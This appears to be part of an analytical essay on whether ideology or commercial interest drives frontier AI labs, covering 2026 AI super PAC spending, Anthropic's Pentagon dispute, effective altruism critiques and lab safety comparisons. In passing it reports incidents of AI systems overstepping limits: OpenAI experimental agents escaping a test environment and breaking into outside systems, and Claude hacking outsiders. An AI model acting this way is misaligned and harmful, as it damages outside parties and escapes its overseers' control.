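| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
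| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on those losing sides, but about $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

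It is hard to tell how many votes the AI money changed. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Democrats also won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Graham and Buckhout might have lost without any AI money on either side.

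The results suggest that opposing the AI industry was safe for a candidate. Abdul El-Sayed, who had called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, won a Senate seat in Michigan. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on the congressional elections. Leading the Future's network spent about $38 million of that, so the industry did not have an overwhelming advantage in money. The rest came from Public First, the Guardrails Alliance and other groups, including a conservative one that belonged to neither network.

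### OpenAI's staff and the second $25 million

Brockman said he had donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Many OpenAI employees disagreed, and criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. They had some reason to, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped found the group.

According to Leading the Future, the Brockmans were going to give $50 million in total, with the second half due in early 2026, but the second $25 million never came. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a blog post on the company's politics. In the published version, OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after the post came out, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt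 terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The *New York Times* made the message public at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Stan also reports that in July some OpenAI employees promised the Guardrails Alliance over $200,000 of their own money, less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to the other side. The employees had influence because OpenAI depends on people who could easily find work at a competitor, not because of their money. OpenAI's leaders had also seen in 2023 how much power the staff had when nearly all of them agreed.

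The staff got the donation cancelled, whereas the Superalignment team had failed to get its promised computing power. One likely reason for the difference is that cancelling the donation cost OpenAI nothing. Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, but his message to staff was about the effect on the company, so the reversal doesn't show that he had changed his mind about regulation.

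Leading the Future lost support from others too. It reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving it money. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark was about tactics, and he could easily have made it while still wanting light regulation.

### Sacks, the Pentagon and Anthropic

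The Trump administration had been attacking Anthropic since well before the elections. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks argued that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to bring about state laws that would hurt startups.

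This can happen, since a large company can afford lawyers and a new one often can't. But it fits Anthropic's record poorly. The company had supported SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but to almost no startups. Amodei also pointed out in his reply that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

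Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was far more serious. The company supplied its AI model, Claude, to the military but wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems.

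Hegseth blamed effective altruism. Forlini quotes him accusing Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic does have many ties to effective altruism, but its two conditions had little to do with the movement's usual arguments, and neither required a utilitarian calculation about future generations. Concern about government surveillance is much older than effective altruism and common in both American parties. On weapons, Amodei made an engineering judgement that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person.

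The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that this ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

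### What OpenAI did in the dispute

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He said the new contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and critics thought the contract's protections mostly restated existing law, which a government can change or interpret loosely.

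A few days later Altman announced stronger wording on surveillance and admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He also said the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and should offer it the same terms.

Altman was therefore defending a competitor while taking over some of its business. He said nothing that resembled the accelerationist case, and an accelerationist would have had no reason to ask for limits. Commercial interest explains the timing well, but it is a weaker explanation for why he spoke up for Anthropic. OpenAI did also have a selfish reason to dislike the precedent, since a government that could punish one AI company over a contract could do the same to another.

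As a result, OpenAI improved its relationship with the government but strained its relationship with some of its employees and users. Anthropic gained a reputation for standing by its limits but lost federal customers.

### The September calls for a slowdown

By September 2026 the public was paying much more attention to AI risk, partly because of security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In mid-September, Altman and Amodei both warned about the danger and supported slowing development, but they disagreed about some of the practical steps. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety together, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. The Associated Press (2026) reported that subscribers to several chatbots sued the chatbots' makers on 18 September, alleging that statements by the companies'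 leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down.

Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. According to Forlini's article, his administration feared falling behind China and thought slower AI progress could bring down the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. Both are old reasons for speed, and neither depends on accelerationist beliefs about the will of the universe.

The administration's public reply focused largely on effective altruism. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that month. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an account linked to the department added that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

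Effective altruists are a convenient target for opponents, who can easily portray them as an out-of-touch elite. They are mostly young, male and highly educated, and a 2024 survey of the movement found that about 70% lean left and 75% are white. Attacking them is also easier than answering the warnings about AI. Altman had never been an effective altruist, and two directors with ties to the movement had voted to dismiss him in 2023. If he also wanted a slowdown, opponents could not discredit the case for one by discrediting effective altruism.

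The administration gave the risks some attention. In October its new Super Intelligence Force held a first meeting and commissioned a report on the dangers of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

### The claim of a coordinated campaign

Some critics think effective altruists organised the whole demand for a slowdown. The most detailed version comes from Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown imposed by the government. He documents several connections:

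- Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of AI companies signed in July.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.
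- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated in April to Public First's Democratic super PAC.
- Two congressmen, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, put forward AI bills on 23 July. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's.

People with long-standing ties to effective altruism helped arrange the employees' open letter, which readers may assume was spontaneous. The movement's donors also fund a good deal of the research and advocacy on AI risk.

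Wang's conclusion goes far beyond what the connections support. The campaign followed an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July, in which more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems. Effective altruists may have been ready to use such an incident, as campaigners of every kind are, but they did not cause it. Messages or plans from before 21 July would be much better evidence of premeditation than old jobs and forum accounts.

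Hedley and Adler also used to work at OpenAI, which is enough to explain why they cared about its safety and knew people who would sign. FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Wang says a "fellow effective altruist" created Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute exists to promote technological progress and has more in common with the techno-optimists.

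The argument from campaign donations has a similar problem. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. If donations from Anthropic made the bill an effective altruist project, Leading the Future's spending would make it an accelerationist one too.

Mathur suspects instead that the companies and investors who ask for regulation hope to shape the rules. He mentions Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who could make billions of dollars when the company sells shares to the public. Tallinn said in September that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was going, and Mathur is inclined to believe him. Tallinn's investment gives him a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but a real slowdown would probably make his shares worth less, at least for a while.

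Public worry also extends far beyond the people effective altruists could have recruited. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini's article cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Wang could still be right, since a successful campaign could have helped to spread the worry. But the administration was campaigning the other way to a much larger audience, and anti-AI feeling seems to have grown anyway. Many voters also had other complaints. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centre construction, which has never been an effective altruist cause.

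### What was left of the accelerationist lab

People who call OpenAI the accelerationist lab can point to Leading the Future. OpenAI's president was one of the group's largest donors, and OpenAI's head of global affairs helped set it up. Their support is better evidence of a wish for light regulation than anything in the emails of 2017 and 2018. But ordinary companies usually want light regulation too, especially when they are about to sell shares, and the donation could be justified without believing that speed is good in itself.

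Some OpenAI employees funded a rival to the super PAC Leading the Future, and others had given to Public First alongside Anthropic's staff. By the autumn, OpenAI had publicly separated itself from Leading the Future, and Altman was asking for a slowdown. The loudest calls for speed now came from Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has an interest in selling more chips.

OpenAI had not become a cautious lab. That autumn, Altman was still saying that people should "accept some bad things" about AI. Aronoff (2026), in *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, objects less to this opinion than to how much he gets to dominate the conversation. She has a point, because his opinions have changed more often than his company's direction. A slowdown that applies to every company would leave OpenAI in about the same place in the race, and supporting one requires very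 little of the company until a government agrees to it.

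## Whether frontier labs are driven by ideology

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave up little by calling for a slowdown, so the call is poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe. Decisions in which a lab's beliefs conflicted with its interests are better evidence.

A lab's behavior is stronger evidence of its motives when labs with other motives would rarely do the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be driven by fear of AI or only by money. If 80% of fearful labs and 60% of money-driven labs would call for regulation, hearing such a call should raise the observer's estimate that the lab is fearful from 50% to only 57%. If 30% of fearful labs and 3% of money-driven labs would hold back a finished product while a competitor launched, seeing a lab do that should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%. Seeing a lab release on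 time should lower the estimate from 50% to only 42%, because most fearful labs would also release.

OpenAI chose caution in releasing GPT-2, before it had anything to sell, but not in deciding how many expensive chips to give the Superalignment team. Still, whether a lab gives up money for caution is an imperfect test of its ideology. A decision that costs money this year may pay for itself later through reputation or recruitment, and some people who fear AI believe they have to race to make it safe.

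### Hao's comparison with religion and empire

Karen Hao based *Empire of AI* on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of whom had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. Hao compares the big AI companies to empires, which take resources that are not theirs, rely on badly paid labour, control what people know about them, and justify these practices as part of a civilising mission. In her account, belief in AGI gives the companies that justification.

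She therefore thinks the Doomers and Boomers have more in common than either would admit. In *Gods and Demons* she describes them as "preaching from the same bible". Both treated AGI as more or less inevitable, focused on the distant future, and claimed the moral authority to keep AI in the hands of their own people.

If she is right, it makes little difference which camp runs a lab, because either would build AGI as fast as it could. Her view fits Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. It also explains why anyone funded AGI research in 2015, which money does not, since there was no product in sight and most investors had safer options. Once ChatGPT had succeeded, even a company that didn't believe in AGI would have had a commercial reason to build larger models.

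Hao's claim about control fits the two movements less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superhuman AI, and the founders of e/acc want it spread so widely that no group can control it. Hao is describing the people who run labs, who are a small part of each movement.

A bigger objection is that Hao discounts the possibility of AGI. Calling a belief religious suggests that its holders lack evidence, but people can also be fervent about a correct forecast. By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks. That is not AGI by OpenAI's definition, but it makes expecting AGI look much more like an ordinary prediction than it did in 2015. Her points about labour and resources would hold even if AGI arrived next year.

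Her interviews also show how hard it is to learn a leader's beliefs by listening to him. Many people were unsure which camp Sam Altman belonged to, because he had seemed sympathetic to each at different times. The more charitable ones thought he was in the middle, with the difficult job of representing everyone in his company. Dario Amodei and the directors who dismissed Altman thought, more harshly, that he told people what they wanted to hear.

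On either explanation, a sympathetic remark from Altman is better evidence of his audience's views than of his own. What he told Elon Musk about Google in 2015 would be stronger evidence if he had said it to someone who admired Google, because people have less reason to say things their listeners won't like unless they believe them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This may also be weak evidence of belief, even if the warning was unwelcome to investors. Companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks and can be sued if they don't, so a lawyer with no opinion about extinction might have insisted on the same sentence.

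### Gebru, Torres and the TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics, blamed effective altruism for the AI race a month after FTX collapsed. She wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) that the movement's ideology was shaping the whole research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

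Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, gave the longer version in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are movements that hope technology will transform humanity or carry it into space. Gebru and Torres argue roughly as follows:

1. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human species by controlling who had children.
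2. Some of them, notably the biologist Julian Huxley, went on to promote transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their present nature.
3. The later movements grew out of transhumanism and share many of its members, donors and ideas.
4. People from these movements founded, funded or staffed the labs that are trying to build AGI.

Conclusion: the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' search for a perfected humanity, and harms people now for the sake of a utopia.

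Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for, and that a machine meant to do everything has no specification to test it against. They would rather have developers build narrow systems for defined purposes. Torres had argued in 2023 that e/acc was a variant of the same ideology as effective altruism, so the fight between the two was a disagreement within that ideology.

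The third and fourth steps contain a lot of truth. The online community that brought AI into effective altruism grew out of discussions of the singularity, and Nick Bostrom counted simulated minds among the lives that humanity might lose. The founders of e/acc don't mind if something other than humanity inherits the future. But an idea's disreputable origins don't make it false. Most effective altruists who worry about extinction would be horrified by eugenics, and their argument doesn't require it.

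The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory in 2023. They objected that it lumps together conflicting philosophies and ignores left-wing transhumanists. The acronym also leaves out Nick Land and Gilles Deleuze, from whom e/acc took much of its vocabulary, and includes many people who have nothing to do with AGI. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the charities GiveWell recommends have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. Olvera, who has attended the movement's conferences since 2017, adds that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

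A more basic problem with the thesis is that it groups people who want AGI banned with people who want it as soon as possible, so it can't be used to predict which of them a lab will follow. NPR includes Geoffrey Hinton in its guide to the factions, but he came to fear AI after a career building neural networks, independently of the movements in the acronym.

Academic researchers have made a narrower case. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, research, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast of early AGI makes a safety career seem urgent, and people who take it up produce more forecasts and research. Members then carry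 their shared assumptions into companies, universities and government.

This is a convincing description of how a set of opinions spreads, though forums, prizes and mentors help most scientific fields grow. It doesn't show whether the members changed what the companies did after joining. To find out, a researcher would need to compare decisions at labs with many such employees with those at labs with few.

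*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that people who see AI as a saviour and people who see it as an existential threat have polarised the debate and made AI harder to govern. The paper still takes long-term risks seriously. Its criticism is relevant to labs' motives because either view can help a company attract investment, by making its product sound powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

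### What the surveys measure

The 2024 survey of effective altruists covered demographics as well as politics, and found that 68.8% of respondents were male and their average age was 32.4, according to Forlini. People reach the survey mostly through the movement's own channels and choose whether to answer, so it probably over-represents the most committed members. It wouldn't include an engineer at a lab who fully agrees with Bostrom but avoids the movement.

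More engineers now work on AI safety without calling themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once used the label and now say only that they work on AI safety. Effective altruists also disagree about how fast AI should develop, and a few want it to go faster.

AI researchers as a whole have answered more relevant questions. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, for a paper called *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked different groups about extinction in slightly different words:

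| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI to cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |

The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it should be less likely, yet the typical answer for it was twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight, since a change of wording can produce it.

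Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and some of them presumably still preferred faster progress. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and answers from 2023 may be badly out of date.

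The evidence about lab employees is patchier. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed the statement asking for tools to pace AI development. Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the signers were a minority of the workforce at the big labs. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, or worried about how their managers would react. The newspaper reports about frightened staff at Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a couple of dozen sources.

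None of these figures measures allegiance to either movement inside a lab. A survey to measure it would have to avoid the labels "effective altruist" and "accelerationist", because people now have good reasons to deny them. Researchers could instead ask employees whether they would accept a year's halt at their own company if no other company stopped, and how the halt would affect the value of their shares.

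### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

If beliefs drive any frontier lab, it should be Anthropic, which has much closer ties to effective altruism than its competitors do.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Nolan writes that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky now works there. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, with about $500 million from FTX. Most of Anthropic's first $704 million therefore came from donors to effective altruist causes.

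Anthropic also built ties to effective altruism into its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can choose directors. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The pledges to charity are more unusual. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic around the end of 2022, remembers a recruiter asking whether he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his shares and saying that all the co-founders had done so. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warns that he is recalling the gist of conversations he mostly didn't write down. Dario Amodei gave a higher figure in January 2026, writing that all the co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth.

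Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruism (EA) label. Dario Amodei was a key figure in the movement's early days but now distances himself from it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Daniela Amodei told *WIRED* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it outdated. Critics find this absurd. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale of its shares to bring the movement billions of dollars.

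The denials are weak evidence because the label has been damaging since FTX collapsed, and became more so once the Trump administration began using it as an insult. But Torres overstates the case. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its largest private investors reportedly included venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). The offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), and the first $704 million was less than 1% of the amount raised.

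Anthropic has a shared creed, though much of it comes from Amodei. He leads the staff with essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that employees call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* report.

The ideology attracts people whom money alone might not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how dangerous advanced AI might be, then left to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), which he says he showed to both organisations' communications staff before publishing. Mikhail Samin, a critic from the same circles, thinks this appeal also does harm. He writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people improve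 the capabilities of Anthropic's models because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Samin gives no source for "dozens", but his point is good. OpenAI's nonprofit status helped it hire researchers in 2015 for less than Facebook would have paid them. Sincere fear of AI among the staff can speed up a lab because it attracts talented people who believe it is safer for that particular lab to move quickly.

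### Two lists of decisions

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of things Anthropic had done that looked like racing. Amodei replied at length with a list of decisions that had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange. It is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a frontier lab puts its beliefs ahead of its commercial interest.

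Amodei's main examples are below. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and the right-hand column gives the likeliest.

| Decision | Likely cost | How it could serve Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Hostility from the White House | Rules that Anthropic already follows bind its rivals |
| Very strict filters on biology questions | Annoyed scientists and lost sales | Less risk of blame for an attack |
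| Delaying the Mythos model | Lost revenue | Time to fix problems that would embarrass the company |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Federal customers | Loyalty from staff and the public |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese companies | Lost revenue | Goodwill in Washington |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the offering's valuation | Good publicity just before selling shares |

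Calvin's list included:

- deals for $500 billion worth of compute, and a team to design Anthropic's own chips;
- heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research;
- a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that a model was safe enough;
- a weaker framework alongside that policy, with no binding rules on using models inside the company;
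- a letter to Congress blaming incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, which Anthropic later walked back;
- a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and called the spending on compute and research ordinary business that predated the employees' call for pacing. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices in Amodei's examples, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced it to.

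The two lists are mostly about different things. Amodei's covers political positions, gifts, and restrictions on who may use Claude and for what. Calvin's most serious items concern how quickly Anthropic builds stronger models. Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its beliefs, but it has seldom given up its position among the leading labs, and the 14-day wait it promised in November was at most a minor exception. Calling the research spending ordinary business doesn't defend it, because people who fear AI want to slow down the ordinary business of frontier labs.

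Amodei could not use a much better example because his list covered only the past year. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic may have lost the most valuable position in the industry by holding back a working chatbot, and fear of starting a race explains the decision better than anything else.

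Anthropic's restraint is still an imperfect test of ideology. Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, and a small company might not have had the chips to serve a hundred million people. The restraint also didn't prevent the race, since a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot helped persuade OpenAI to hurry. Anthropic may have concluded that holding back does no good, in which case it later sped up because it had changed its mind about tactics, not because it had lost its beliefs.

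Amodei would say that speed follows from his beliefs, because a company can pull its competitors towards better practices only from the frontier. This makes the theory that ideology drives the labs hard to test, since belief could explain Anthropic's decision whether it slowed down or raced. A company could address this by saying in advance when it would stop. Anthropic had made such a promise, but changed it when it began to matter.

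Caution has also not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. The company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, ahead of OpenAI, and companies were still paying premium prices for its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic might be worth even more if it were less cautious, but a bank or a hospital may prefer to buy from a lab known for caution, so some of the sacrifices on Amodei's list may have been profitable.

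### The labs side by side

If labs with different beliefs behave alike, incentives probably explain more of their behavior than ideology does. The Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade the companies' safety practices in July 2025.

| Lab | Who controls it | Leaders' view of extinction risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholders, with a trust that chooses directors | Serious | C+ |
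| OpenAI | A nonprofit that appoints the directors | Serious, at least in Altman's 2023 writing | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Serious; Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement on it | C− |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Serious | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through special voting shares | Dismissive; its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the idea | D |

The order of the top three labs matches how close each is to effective altruism, though the institute shares the movement's worries and may reward practices that effective altruists like. Musk has feared extinction for longer than almost anyone else in the industry and was an early donor to the institute, while LeCun thought the fear was ridiculous. Yet their companies were the bottom two, with the same grade, so a leader's belief is clearly not enough to earn a lab a high one. Safety staff may matter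 more, since the top three labs had hired far more of the people who work on extinction risk.

A lab's beliefs make almost no difference to when it releases models. In November 2025, four labs with different attitudes to risk released new models within twelve days: OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google Gemini 3 on the 18th, and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Meta, which had fallen behind, did not release one in that period.

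Spending is harder to compare because Google and Meta pay for data centres largely out of advertising profits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI need investors and long contracts with suppliers. But a lab that signs deals for $500 billion of compute is plainly trying to keep up with companies that have no ties to effective altruism.

All five labs have published a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. This pattern fits Amodei's "Race to the Top", but sixteen companies had promised to write such frameworks at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, so governments may have influenced the later ones more than Anthropic did. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company's strategy,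 suggests that even the similarities between the first three could be separate responses to the same regulatory pressure.

The frameworks have also weakened in similar ways. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next year, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. The two labs' founders had quarrelled over safety, but both labs chose much the same response to a less careful rival.

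The labs still differ in several ways:

- **Open models.** Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and nobody can withdraw a model after that. Anthropic has never released one of its main models this way.
- **Safety reports.** Anthropic usually publishes a long report with each new model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model did, and xAI released Grok 4 without one.
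- **Military use.** Anthropic lost federal business over two conditions, and OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused.
- **Exports.** Anthropic supports controls on selling advanced chips to China, and by Mowshowitz's account OpenAI has stopped supporting them.

These differences matter to customers, and perhaps to anyone who might otherwise have got a model's help with a weapon. They mostly concern what a lab does with its models after building them.

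### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

Some critics accuse effective altruists of trying to stop the AI industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to stop them. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The article appeared on the day Anthropic went public. The same website had published Dan Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians in AI labs two months earlier.

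The financial part of his argument is strong. Anthropic's value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. A charity's expected gift of shares worth $10 billion at the first day's close would have fallen to roughly $6 billion. A ban on building superintelligence could easily lower the price more than an ordinary bad week. Pledging the shares to charity, in line with the old advice to earn to give, removes the selfish motive. But a donor who plans to save lives with the money has, if anything, a more respectable reason to want the price to rise, even at a company that its own employees think might kill everyone.

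Robinson told AFP, in an article that eNCA republished, that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has received much more of the movement's money for years. Williams could accept both points and still think that the effective altruists who work on AI are compromised. Robinson was also a trustee of Anthropic's trust, so he is hardly neutral.

People close to the movement have been attacking Anthropic in public. On 18 November, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, issued a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. The centre criticised Anthropic despite having received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Steven Adler, who helped organise the employees' statement in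 July, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Effective altruists can also say that they worked on AI safety when almost nobody else would. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended one of the movement's conferences in October, told AFP that without those pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. He probably overstates this, since Hinton and others came to the same fear on their own, but the movement paid for much of the early research.

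Effective altruists aren't necessarily the right people to finish the work just because they started it. The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 mostly did so without relying on Bostrom's arithmetic, and they own no founders' shares. Williams is right that a campaign to stop the labs would be better off led by people like them. The campaign would still need people who understand the models, many of whom have worked at the labs and hold their stock. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the money into assets whose value doesn't rise and fall with AI.
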